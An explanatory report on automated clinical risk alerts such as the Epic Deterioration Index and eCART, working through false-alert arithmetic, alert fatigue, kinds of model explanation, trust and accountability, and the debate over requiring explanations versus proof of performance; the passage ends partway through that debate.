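# Explaining automated risk alerts to the caregivers who act on them: trust and accountability

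## How a risk alert is produced and what explaining it can mean

A risk alert is a warning that a computer system sends to a caregiver when a statistical model's estimate of a patient's risk passes a set threshold. Hospitals use such alerts for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), for falls, and for clinical deterioration, the general worsening that can end in intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. The models use vital signs and laboratory results that staff already enter in the electronic health record, and they have spread quickly. Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a model from the records company Epic Systems, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024). "Caregiver" here means anyone who has to act on the alert, whether a nurse, a physician,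 or a worker in a care home or a private home.

Many alerts give a number but no reason, and people disagree about whether that is good enough. Some want an explanation with every alert. Others would accept proof that the model performs well, regardless of how it works. A third group would allow only models simple enough to read directly, and a fourth would have the hospital vet the model so that the nurse on shift doesn't need to. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how an alert is produced and what different people mean by "explaining" one.

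### From the record to the bedside

Stanford Hospital's pathway, which Gallo and colleagues evaluated, is typical. Every 15 minutes, the Epic Deterioration Index uses 31 clinical measures from a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher estimated risk that the patient will need the hospital's rapid response team, move to intensive care, suffer a cardiopulmonary arrest or die. Stanford first tested how well the model predicted deterioration 6 to 18 hours ahead in 6,232 of its own patients, and set the alert threshold at 65. When a score reached that threshold, the system messaged the patient's nurse and physician together, with instructions to hold a short structured huddle, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The message did not require any particular treatment.

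In many hospitals the nurse handles the alert alone at first. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a British points system for vital signs. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* reports that the second version of NEWS can generate over 35 alerts per 100 patient-days in a typical acute hospital. Ward nurses may filter these before a physician hears of them, with good reason, since some patients normally have a raised score and exertion or stress can raise another patient's for an hour. The nurse goes to the bedside, perhaps repeats a doubtful measurement, compares the patient's condition with the day before, and decides whether to call for help, which hospitals call escalation. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* cites estimates that staff fail to escalate in 10% to 50% of cases. A few hospitals assign this job to someone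 other than the ward nurse. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* describes one program, the Advanced Alert Monitor, in which dedicated surveillance teams work with the predictions and follow up on the patients.

The model uses only the patient's record. Entries are often late or patchy, and clinicians often notice subtle signs of decline before any score changes, as *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* points out. A nurse who has spent the morning with a patient may know that he has gone grey, or that his daughter thinks he isn't himself, but neither observation is among the 31 measures. Such observations are the main thing a caregiver can use to second-guess a score.

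### Forty right alerts and ninety-five wrong ones

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate. Its model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it triggers an alert for 80% of the patients who will deteriorate: 40 of the 50. Its specificity is 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of the patients who won't. That sounds respectable, but there are 950 of those patients, and the remaining 10% of them produce 95 alerts. Staff receive 135 alerts and 40 are right. The share of alerts that turn out right is the positive predictive value, here about 30%. With *p* for the proportion of patients who deteriorate (the base rate), the general formula is

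$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

Because stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by nineteen to one, even a small error rate among stable patients can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

The invented figures are close to real ones. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses, where 4.6% of patients deteriorated, meaning they went from the ward to intensive care or died on the ward. A machine-learning model named eCART performed best. At the higher of two thresholds, it triggered in 46,682 admissions and identified 12,711 of the 16,693 deteriorations, giving a sensitivity of 76%, a specificity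 of 90% and a positive predictive value of 27%. The original NEWS, at its lower threshold, triggered in 115,301 admissions and identified 14,055 deteriorations, so about one in eight alerted patients deteriorated.

Even 27% may be too high. Edelson and colleagues list a company, AgileMD, among their affiliations, and eCART did worse on a different set of patients. Counting each score reading separately, they report a positive predictive value of 23.3% at a threshold of 97, while *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports 14.2% at the same threshold.

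An alert counts as right if the patient deteriorates within some window, often 24 hours. If the nurse responds well and the patient recovers, the alert may be counted as false. A right alert can also come too late to be useful. At the higher threshold in Edelson and colleagues' comparison, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART and one hour for the Epic index.

Still, the caregiver's problem is clear enough. There are 135 messages that look alike, and somebody has to sort the 40 from the 95. An explanation is useful so far as it helps with that. One that makes staff more confident in all 135 equally gets more of the right alerts followed and more of the wrong ones too, and no sorting has taken place. (And no explanation of any alert can help the ten deteriorating patients who never triggered one.)

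How much the sorting matters depends on what staff must do in response to an alert. In the example, each right alert comes with 2.4 wrong ones, which is acceptable if the response is a two-minute look at the patient but far too many if it is a bed in intensive care. Stanford chose its threshold of 65 after a study in which precision (another name for positive predictive value) and sensitivity were both just 20%, so staff could expect four alerts in five to be wrong. Yet Gallo and colleagues estimated that, for patients right at the threshold, the alert and the huddle together cut the rate of rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and arrests by 10.4 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval (0.8 to 20.1 points). They found no clear effect on deaths and could not say whether the alert or the huddle was responsible for the reduction. Still, a mediocre alert can evidently be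 useful when the response is well organised and takes little effort.

### Alert fatigue

False alerts also change how people treat the next alert. In a 1997 review of how people use automation of all kinds, Parasuraman and Riley described how operators commonly neglect a system because of its false alarms. This often happens because whoever set the alarm ignored the base rate when trading false alarms against missed events, a mistake illustrated by the 95 wrong alerts above.

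In hospitals, the result is usually called alert fatigue. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, mostly about medication and best-practice alerts. The doctors described not noticing alerts at all, recognising them by colour or title and dismissing them unread, or clicking them away by habit. One compared the work to whack-a-mole. Others complained that some alerts took too much effort to understand. Newton and colleagues conclude that fatigue comes in degrees and varies with the shift, the person and the time of day.

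The best numbers come from a neighbouring field. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians and more than a million reminders about things like vaccines and screening. With each additional reminder per patient visit, the likelihood that a clinician would accept one fell by 30%. Repeated reminders for the same patient also reduced acceptance. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, so they found no evidence that clinicians get used to an alert, though several of Newton's doctors said that they had. Six reminders and 20 interviews are too few to settle the question, and a reminder to vaccinate is very different from a warning that a patient may die tonight.

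For nurses, the evidence closest to risk alerts concerns wearable monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerting. Of these, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some of the studies, staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

If tired staff dismissed half of the 135 alerts in the earlier example without looking, they would skip about 47 pointless checks but miss 20 correct alerts. Of the alerts they still followed, 30% would be correct, exactly as before, so fatigue would save time without helping staff separate correct alerts from false ones. An override is a caregiver's recorded decision not to follow an alert. A high override rate does not prove fatigue, because even a caregiver who judged every alert correctly would override 95 of the 135. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden,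 and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against reading an override as inattention, since the message may have been a duplicate or the nurse may have had a sound clinical reason.

Explanations also take time to read. If each takes a minute, staff spend over two hours reading 135 of them, mostly for patients who were never in danger.

### Why a score can be opaque

People often use "black box" as a single label for at least three different defects in these models, which need different remedies.

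Complexity is a familiar obstacle to explaining an alert. eCART is a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Printing out every tree or publishing the code wouldn't help a nurse understand the alert. A simpler model might help, or a way of summarising the complicated one.

Commercial secrecy can make a simple model just as opaque as a complex one. The Epic Deterioration Index is an ordinal logistic regression, one of the more readable kinds of model. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. But Epic had not publicly shared the details of its structure, parameters or training when *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* compared it with other scores. Without those details, people outside Epic cannot work out the index themselves, whereas anyone can work out a NEWS score from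 its published rules.

Information can also be missing because the vendor hasn't written it down, though it may have no objection to sharing it. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, condensed 15 guidelines on what developers of clinical models should report into 220 items. They then read the briefs that Epic supplied to customers in March 2021 for 12 widely used models, including its models for sepsis, deterioration and falls. The median brief covered 39% of the items that applied to it. All 12 described how to use the model in care and gave a standard measure of accuracy. None gave a confidence interval for that accuracy, and at most one listed the model's most predictive inputs or warned users when to stop relying on it. Some of the omissions are harmless, since the guidelines together include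 28 different performance measures and no one needs them all, but omitting a warning about when to stop relying on the model is not. The briefs may have improved since 2021.

### What an explanation can look like

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main ways researchers classify explainable AI methods. An explanation is intrinsic when people can follow the model's own workings, or post hoc when a separate procedure analyses a finished model. It is also either global, covering how the model behaves across all patients, or local, covering one prediction. On a screen, a caregiver will see something like the entries below rather than these terms. The entries are all for the same invented patient, a 78-year-old woman two days after a hip operation.

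| Form | What the caregiver reads |
|---|---|
| No explanation | High risk of deterioration. Score 71 (threshold 65). |
| Model documentation | For adult ward patients. Estimates the risk of intensive care transfer or death within 24 hours. Built on records from three hospitals, 2016–2019. About 3 alerts in 10 are right. Not tested after major trauma. |
| List of contributing factors | Breathing rate 26: +14. Oxygen by mask: +9. Age 78: +6. Normal blood pressure: −4. |
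| Plain-language reason | The score rose mainly because she is breathing faster than last night and now needs oxygen. |
| Stated uncertainty | Estimated risk 30%, plausible range 15% to 45%. The latest blood test is 19 hours old. |

Model documentation is a global explanation. It is identical for all 135 alerts, so it doesn't help distinguish one from another. The nurse can use it to get the right starting point (three in ten) and to check whether the model suits this patient.

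The list of factors is a local explanation, meaning that it covers only this alert. If the model is simple enough to read, the list can be the calculation itself. For a more complicated model, a post hoc method, most often SHAP, estimates each input's contribution by dividing the score among the inputs. The nurse can check the listed factors. If the breathing rate of 26 was a typing error, she can discount the alert immediately. If it was accurate, the list helps her little in judging the alert, because it explains the score without showing that the score is correct. The list for a wrong alert can look just as convincing.

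A plain-language reason puts the same material in a sentence. It is quicker to read, but it omits the weights and the factors that pointed the other way, and readers may mistake it for a diagnosis. Stated uncertainty indicates how far to believe the score, though not why it is high. This is closer to what sorting alerts requires, provided the stated range is accurate.

*Be Really Careful about That* reports interviews with 15 experienced physicians and nurses who tried prototype displays. Some cared less about how the score was put together than about which way it was moving, how it fitted the rest of the patient's situation, and what they could do about it. One remarked that "if age is 95% of the value, I'm not going to change her age." The 12 clinicians in *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact* (2024) worked through simulated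 sepsis cases and at first did not mention the score. When prompted, they were unsure how to apply it, but they wanted to know what went into it and to see evidence that it had been validated. These are small studies of mock-ups and report only what people say they want, but both groups seem to have asked for more than a list of factors.

### Trust and reliance

Research on automation gives good reasons not to judge an explanation by whether it makes caregivers trust the alerts more. Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something or someone will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose. Reliance is behaviour, in this case following the alert or rejecting it. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A nurse may trust an alert but have no time to act on it, or distrust it but follow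 it because the ward's protocol requires it. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't replace a count of how often caregivers followed or rejected the alerts.

People can trust a system too much as well as too little. When their trust exceeds what the system can do, they tend towards misuse, which means relying on it where they shouldn't. Lee and See mention the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. A related habit, accepting a machine's output without adequate checking, is called automation bias. When trust falls short of what the system can do, the result is disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley, who classified the failures this way, also described automation "abuse", in which designers and managers install a system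 without due regard for how it will affect the people working with it. An example would be a manager who sets an alert threshold without asking how many alerts a nurse can handle.

For a single alert there are four possible outcomes:

| | Caregiver follows the alert | Caregiver rejects the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert is right** (40) | The patient gets help early | Disuse: a chance to help is lost |
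| **Alert is wrong** (95) | Misuse: wasted time, perhaps needless tests | A correct override |

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the actual reliability of the alerts, so that cases land in the top-left and bottom-right cells. Lee and See use calibration more narrowly, to mean a match between a person's trust and the system's capability. A nurse who has learned that 30% of alerts are right is well calibrated in that sense but still doesn't know which 30%. For that she needs what they call specificity (unrelated to the statistical term above), which is trust that tracks how capable the system is at this moment, in this situation. Model documentation can supply the overall match, but specificity requires information that differs from one alert to the next, whether it comes from the screen or from looking at the patient.

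Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust in a system, which are its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why it was built). Most of the disagreement over explanation is between people who ask for proof, and so want trust to rest on performance, and people who ask for reasons, and so want it to rest on process. Lee and See report that trust with several bases tends to be sturdier than trust with one. This is an argument for offering both proof and reasons, though sturdy trust is good only if the system is trustworthy.

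The table treats following an alert as all or nothing, which it rarely is. A nurse who checks on a patient after an alert and finds her well has hardly misused the alert. Misuse starts when staff go ahead with tests or a transfer based on the score alone.

### Accountability and liability

A caregiver who follows or rejects an alert may later be accountable for that decision, liable for it, or both. Accountability means having to give reasons to the patient, the family, a colleague or a review panel. Liability means having to pay or face discipline. The two often do not coincide. For example, a nurse may have to account for an override that harmed nobody, while an employer may have to pay for a nurse's mistake even if she has explained it fully and honestly.

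The first problem with opaque alerts is accountability. A nurse who calls the physician at 3 a.m. because of a score of 71 can report what she saw at the bedside, but she can't explain why the score is so high. If she rejects the alert and the patient collapses, she has to justify rejecting a warning whose basis nobody showed her. She could cite an explanation if she had one, but a review panel could also hold it against her ("the screen showed that the patient's breathing was getting worse"), so caregivers may not always be safer with an explanation.

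Clinicians may also record a reason for their response to an alert without having had one. In interviews by Newton and colleagues, one junior doctor said that nobody had taught them how to respond to alerts, "so you just choose something that makes sense." Another recalled often picking "advice ignored" as a junior without really understanding why.

### Outside the hospital

The clinicians in the studies above worked in hospitals or primary-care clinics. None of those studies recruited care-home or home-care workers, so what follows is inferred from those workers' circumstances.

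A hospital nurse who doubts an alert can take a fresh set of vital signs, understand them, and have a physician there in minutes, but a home-care worker may have no clinical training and only a phone and half an hour with the client. She can't easily check a list of contributing factors, and "breathing rate 26: +14" may mean nothing to her. A plain sentence and an instruction (count her breaths for a minute, and if there are more than 24, ring this number) would serve her better, though they would also shift the judgement from her to whoever wrote the instruction.

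A larger share of alerts is also likely to be wrong among people living at home or in a care home, because most of them are not acutely ill and fewer are about to deteriorate on any given day. If 10 people in 1,000 will deteriorate instead of 50, the same model, with its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, gives 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 7%. Each false alert may also do more harm, since following it can mean an ambulance and a night in an emergency department for a frail person who was fine at home.

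A caregiver who has visited the same woman every morning for two years may be the best judge of whether something has changed, and a score built on hospital records includes none of what the caregiver knows.

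## The case for requiring an explanation with every alert

To judge an alert, a home-care worker who has known her client for two years needs both that knowledge and the reason the score went up. People who want an explanation with every alert argue that she can't use her knowledge properly without that reason, and that the same is true of a ward nurse or a physician.

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, conclude that leaving explanations out of clinical decision support threatens core values of medicine. They would accept good performance on its own only where an explanation is impossible. *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* (2025) argues for adding "explicability" to the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice). Explicability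 covers both how a system works and who is responsible for how it works. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, ask for less, proposing a minimum standard of explanation.

Nursing research tends to link explanation to trust and accountability. *Contributions of Artificial Intelligence to Decision Making in Nursing*, a 2026 review, makes this link in intensive care and long-term care, and adds that novice nurses could learn from seeing a system's reasoning. *Leading with AI in critical care nursing* (2024), an interview study, also stresses clear explanations. The nurses interviewed wanted to be sure that AI would not replace them in speaking up for what their patients wanted.

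In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) examined these arguments one by one across 34 publications and found no consensus and no shift towards either side over time. They conclude that the arguments justify rejecting opaque systems that make decisions themselves, but not opaque systems that advise a clinician who decides. Most risk alerts only advise, so if Blackman and Veerapen are right, explanations may still be useful, but the case for requiring them mostly fails.

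Some medical tools work well enough without an explanation for each result. With a blood test, for example, staff can learn which chemical reaction produces the result, but they can't explain why one sample gave a particular number. Amann and colleagues accept that this kind of general explanation may also be enough for some AI systems, depending on the risk. Requiring an explanation with every alert is therefore stricter than what they ask for, and anyone who proposes it has to show why a general explanation isn't enough.

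### Reasons a professional can give

A nurse who wakes a physician or starts a sepsis protocol must, as a professional, be able to give reasons for doing so. If her only reason is that the system gave a score of 71, she is passing on a conclusion she had no part in reaching. So whoever expects her to act on the score owes her an explanation of it. Holm, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, argues that because clinicians are responsible for justifying their judgements about a patient, they should have the means to do so. Amann and colleagues warn that physicians who can't question a system may follow it dogmatically to avoid blame.

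Blackman and Veerapen argue that a clinician can have a reason to act on a score that comes without an explanation. Doctors prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works, and about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. If a good track record is reason enough to give a drug, it should be reason enough to act on an alert. A nurse who knows from the model documentation that three in ten patients with a similar alert get worse has a good reason to spend two minutes checking on the patient.

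The comparison with guidelines is weaker than it looks, though. A guideline may lack evidence, but anyone can read it to see which finding calls for which action. A nurse can therefore tell when it wasn't written for patients like hers, which she can't do with an opaque alert.

Amann and colleagues argue that although medicine often has to do without explanations, this doesn't excuse doing without one that is available. This is reasonable, but it shows only that explanations are good to have, not that the nurse lacks a reason to act without one. Whether she has enough reason depends on what she is about to do. A stated error rate is enough for a quick look at the patient, but not for antibiotics or a transfer to intensive care. The reasons missing in those cases are facts about the patient, which she or the physician can get only by examining him. The argument from professional reasons therefore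 supports good model documentation with an honest error rate, which vendors do not reliably supply, judging by the briefs that Lu and colleagues read.

### Facts the model doesn't have

A more practical argument is that explanations help caregivers catch errors. A caregiver needs to know which inputs raised the score to tell whether what she knows about the patient gives her reason to doubt the alert.

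Take an invented patient, a 66-year-old man three days after a knee operation. At 10:40 his nurse receives an alert with a score of 71, against a threshold of 65, and this list:

| Input | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Heart rate 118 | +13 |
| Breathing rate 22 | +5 |
| Age 66 | +4 |
| Normal oxygen level | −3 |

The nurse knows that the physiotherapist had the patient on the stairs until 10:30, and that an assistant took his vital signs as he sat down. Without the 13 points for heart rate, the score would be 58, below the threshold. (This subtraction is exact in a simple points system but only approximate in a complicated model.) She lets him rest for 15 minutes and measures again. His heart rate is 82 and his breathing rate 16, so she records the alert as false. Without the list, she would still have gone to the bedside and probably reached the same conclusion, but only after checking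 everything.

This model has no input for physiotherapy, so it will make the same mistake whenever someone measures a patient right after exercise. Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors like this one, and much less with random ones. A nurse who keeps seeing heart rate at the top of the list after physiotherapy can report the pattern, and the hospital can change when staff take measurements.

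The same list could also mislead her. A fast heart rate and quick breathing a few days after a knee operation can be signs of a blood clot in the lung, but she could easily attribute them to physiotherapy and ignore them. The second measurement protects the patient from this mistake.

Such lists can help only if nurses dismiss a larger share of the wrong alerts than of the right ones. In the hospital with 135 alerts, 40 are right and 95 wrong. If the lists lead nurses to dismiss 20 of the wrong alerts (21%) and 2 of the right ones (5%), they follow 113 alerts, 38 of them right. The positive predictive value among the alerts they follow rises from 30% to 34%. They skip 20 unnecessary checks but miss two patients who were deteriorating. Only experiments can show whether caregivers can tell right alerts from wrong ones this well, and Blackman and Veerapen cite findings that clinicians struggle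 to distinguish accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

Caregivers also have to read the list, and they may not always want to. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, studied 16 staff at one HIV clinic in South Carolina, including four physicians, three pharmacists, two nurse practitioners, two social workers and a registered nurse. Each thought aloud while using a mock-up with three invented patients, then completed a survey and an interview. The mock-up showed each patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment stops controlling the virus, and the factors behind that risk. It used LIME, another method for estimating how much each input contributed. One participant said they might open the explanation if the rating clashed with their own impression, but probably wouldn't if the two matched.

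Wu and colleagues treat this as a general pattern among their participants, though they quote only this one remark to support it. It sounds like how a busy person would behave. It is also an argument for explanations *on request*, which would spare staff from reading 135 of them. But a nurse who reads the list only when she disagrees with the alert will never catch a mistake that she and the model both make. Amann and colleagues similarly expect random errors to go unnoticed when the tool and the physician agree.

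The clinic's staff readily named facts the model should have considered but didn't, such as homelessness, insurance and whether a patient's family had disowned them. One explained that a homeless patient may have nowhere to receive medication. Another wanted dates on entries such as drug use, which might be years old. Intensive care managers interviewed for *Barriers and Facilitators to AI Implementation in Intensive Care Units in China* (2026) likewise thought current systems handled complex or unusual cases poorly. A caregiver needs only a general list of a model's inputs to know that it ignores housing, but she needs a case-level explanation to know that one heart rate, taken at the wrong moment, triggered *this* alert.

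The contents of the list also matter. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model that suggests which treatment a new patient needs. Seeing the factors against a prediction as well as those for it, and how uncertain the prediction was, helped them trust the model. They were still willing to rely on it only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, and wanted continuing evidence of how well it performed.

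### Knowing what to do next

A warning is useful only if it leads to action, and the right action depends on what is wrong with the patient. Supporters of the requirement argue that caregivers can learn this from an explanation.

Some of the HIV clinicians felt strongly about this. One clinician could already judge risk from a patient's viral load and wanted "something to intervene on" instead. Another said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transportation, they would address that first.

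An explanation of a risk score lists the inputs that raised the prediction, which may not be what is making the patient ill. In a well-known example that Blackman and Veerapen recount, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as *less* likely to do badly, because hospitals had been treating such patients aggressively in intensive care. An explanation that included "asthma: −5" would have described the model accurately but would have been a dangerous guide to treatment.

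Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, ran into the same problem. They interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. All 15 looked at one patient case, based on seven laboratory values, with three kinds of explanation:

- a SHAP bar chart of the seven values
- a table of counterfactuals, which are small changes to the values that would have lowered the predicted risk
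- a short rule ("anchor") giving two values that were enough to put the patient in the high-risk band

Twelve participants ranked the bar chart first, and ten ranked the rule last, often because they learned nothing new from it. The counterfactuals come closest to guidance on what a clinician should do, and some participants found them useful for thinking about treatment, but others saw a danger in them. The table implied that a higher hemoglobin level would reduce the risk, and one cardiologist feared that "this might prompt someone to give a transfusion", which would have been the wrong step. The internist pointed out that nobody can directly change NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. Six participants misread the alternative scenarios as a sequence over time.

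The bar chart's popularity also needs careful interpretation. Ten participants said it fitted their clinical experience, and one said they would have guessed the top factor. No participant saw a wrong prediction. Haas and colleagues have shown which display clinicians like when it mostly confirms what they already think, but that display may not help them with a false alert.

A list of the factors behind an alert is a reasonable prompt for action when it points to a problem that staff would want to fix anyway, and a poor guide otherwise. If the list includes homelessness, finding the patient somewhere to live is worth doing whatever the model has calculated, so acting on that factor does little harm if the explanation is wrong. If the list includes hemoglobin, staff still have to establish that the patient needs a blood transfusion before giving one.

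Hospitals can also attach an action to an alert without explaining the alert. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of professionals' views, reports that staff value predictions that come with specific interventions. Stanford's huddle used a checklist of possible causes, which works without an explanation of the score. For a ward nurse with a deteriorating patient, a good checklist may well be more useful than a list of factors. A case-level explanation helps most when different problems need different people, as at the HIV clinic, where staff could use the main factor to decide whether to ring the pharmacist or the social worker.

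### Persuading a physician and justifying an override

A ward nurse usually can't order treatment herself, so she has to convince a busy physician who has probably seen many false alerts. A score of 71 is much easier to dismiss than "her breathing has gone from 16 to 26 since midnight and she's now on oxygen." Overriding an alert also takes some justification. Amann and colleagues claim that explanations make it possible to resolve a disagreement between a system and a human expert, whichever is mistaken.

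Blackman and Veerapen reply that using a tool doesn't mean agreeing with it. In their view, clinicians consult an opaque system as they would a guideline, alongside everything else they know, and have a duty to be critical of it whether or not it provides an explanation. That describes a senior physician well enough, but a nurse has less freedom, since a protocol may oblige her to escalate at 65 and she may be disciplined for an override that goes badly.

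An explanation is convenient for escalation but not essential. The nurse can quote the breathing rates directly from the patient's record, and a list just saves her the time of finding them.

The list matters much more for an override. With it, the nurse in the physiotherapy case can write, "Alert based mainly on heart rate of 118 taken after exercise. 82 after rest." Without it, she can record only that the patient looked well and his measurements were normal. If a sceptical reviewer said the model may have detected something she couldn't see, she would have no reply, and model documentation wouldn't help because it doesn't cover this particular alert. This is the most convincing argument for case-level explanations. It also means the hospital should store the explanation with the alert, because a list generated months later, after the vendor has updated the model, might not match what the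 nurse saw.

Clinicians in the German study showed only mild interest in using the bar chart in discussions with colleagues. Three of the 15 mentioned that it would help, and two had doubts. But most of the clinicians were cardiologists, who seldom need anyone's permission to act on their own judgement.

### Telling the patient

Patients are entitled to know why someone is treating them. If an alert is part of the reason, the caregiver has to be able to explain it, which she can't do unless she was given an explanation herself. Amann and colleagues think opaque systems can undermine informed consent in this way. They also worry about patients finding out afterwards that a recommendation came from a system nobody could explain.

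However, they would have a physician tell the patient only the basics of what the model takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples, much as a patient before an MRI scan hears about the basic principle and the risks. This information is general, so it fits in the model documentation. They also think a patient who cares more about relief from suffering than about survival should know if developers built the model with survival in mind. That can fit in the documentation too, because one sentence can explain it to every patient.

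Blackman and Veerapen doubt that consent requires even an explanation of the mechanism. They cite estimates that up to two thirds of patients never get a biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and doctors reach some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. Nobody argues that these patients can't consent to treatment.

They are probably right about consent, but patients have other reasons to ask. A man whose nurse wakes him at 3 a.m. to take his blood pressure will want to know why, and "your breathing has got faster" is a kinder answer than "the computer flagged you". One member of staff at the HIV clinic wanted to show patients the charts so that they could see what happened when they stopped taking their medicine, which makes particular sense where patients manage their own treatment. A cardiologist in Germany thought that patients had little use for exact numbers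 and mainly wanted to hear whether things would get worse, get better or stay the same. A plain-language reason would therefore do for most bedside conversations, and a nurse who has just examined the patient can often supply it herself.

### Exposing bias

A model built on records of unequal care may be wrong more often for some groups of patients than for others. If people can see which inputs drive the scores, they may notice one that shouldn't matter. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that seemed very good at picking out high-risk patients from their x-rays because it had learned to recognise the machine the hospital used for patients in intensive care. Its performance collapsed elsewhere. Explanation methods can reveal this kind of fault.

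Developers are best placed to use explanations to check a model, and Amann and colleagues present the x-ray example as a reason for them to do so before clinical testing starts. A nurse on one ward sees much less of how the model performs. If it caught 80% of deteriorating white patients but only 60% of deteriorating Black patients, every list of factors she read could still look reasonable, because the model produces no alert, and therefore no list, for the patients it misses. To detect the disparity, she would need a count of hits and misses for each group, which belongs in the model documentation.

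Blackman and Veerapen add that explaining a model does not improve the data behind it. According to the 2023 editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues hold that accuracy is sufficient for everyday clinical decisions and that the best reason to demand explanations is to improve future care. If so, the people who most need explanations are those who can change the model, and they can study many alerts at once.

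### When nobody is free to disagree

Blackman and Veerapen do find one argument convincing. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) argues that fair procedure demands explainability when a hospital uses AI to allocate scarce resources. A patient who doesn't get the last intensive care bed should be able to learn the reasons and challenge them, however accurate the system is. Blackman and Veerapen accept that such fairness, together with European fundamental rights, rules out opaque systems that decide by themselves. They don't think it rules out an opaque system that advises a person, because the patient can ask that person for reasons.

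This works only if the person really decides. At Stanford, the nurse and physician clearly did, since the alert prompted them to talk and required no particular treatment. But if a hospital used the score to rank patients for its last bed and discouraged staff from changing the order, the decision would effectively be automated, even if a physician signed the form. A home-care worker told to call an ambulance whenever the alert sounds is in much the same position, because she has no authority to change the decision she carries out. By Blackman and Veerapen's own reasoning, she and her client have a stronger claim to an explanation than a cardiologist who is free to disagree.

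## The case for requiring proof of performance instead

A cardiologist who is free to disagree with an alert still needs a reason to take it seriously. Supporters of requiring proof of performance think the best reason is a good test. They would let a hospital use a model that nobody can explain if someone has measured how often it is right for the decision at hand and, ideally, shown that patients do better with it. The people who build, sell and buy the model would be responsible for providing that evidence, and the nurse on shift would receive a score and an accurate error rate.

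### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The argument starts from the comparison with drugs such as lithium, which doctors prescribe without fully knowing how they work. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Aristotle noticed that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on good explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking it were getting lung cancer and dying at higher rates than those who weren't.

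A clinician's judgement can be as opaque as a model's. A physician who adjusts a guideline for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say how she did it, and an equally good colleague might do it differently. A hospital can at least run a model on thousands of old records and count the mistakes.

Supporters of proof also argue that the pneumonia model's low scores for patients with asthma were correct, given the care those patients usually got. In their view, the danger was in using the model to decide who could do without intensive care, which nobody had tested it for. Their remedy is to state which decision a model has passed a test for and to use it only for that decision.

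Requiring explanations may also reduce accuracy if it means using a simpler model. If the hospital with 50 deteriorating patients switched to a more readable model with a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80%, it would miss five more of them. This objection doesn't apply to a SHAP list, which leaves the score unchanged, so anyone who objects to the list has to show that it's useless or misleading.

### False reassurance

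Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks explanations may make things worse. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that her research suggests people see AI as more trustworthy when its outputs are explained, even when it is less accurate. If that holds on a ward, staff who get a list of factors with each of the 135 alerts will follow more of the 95 wrong ones.

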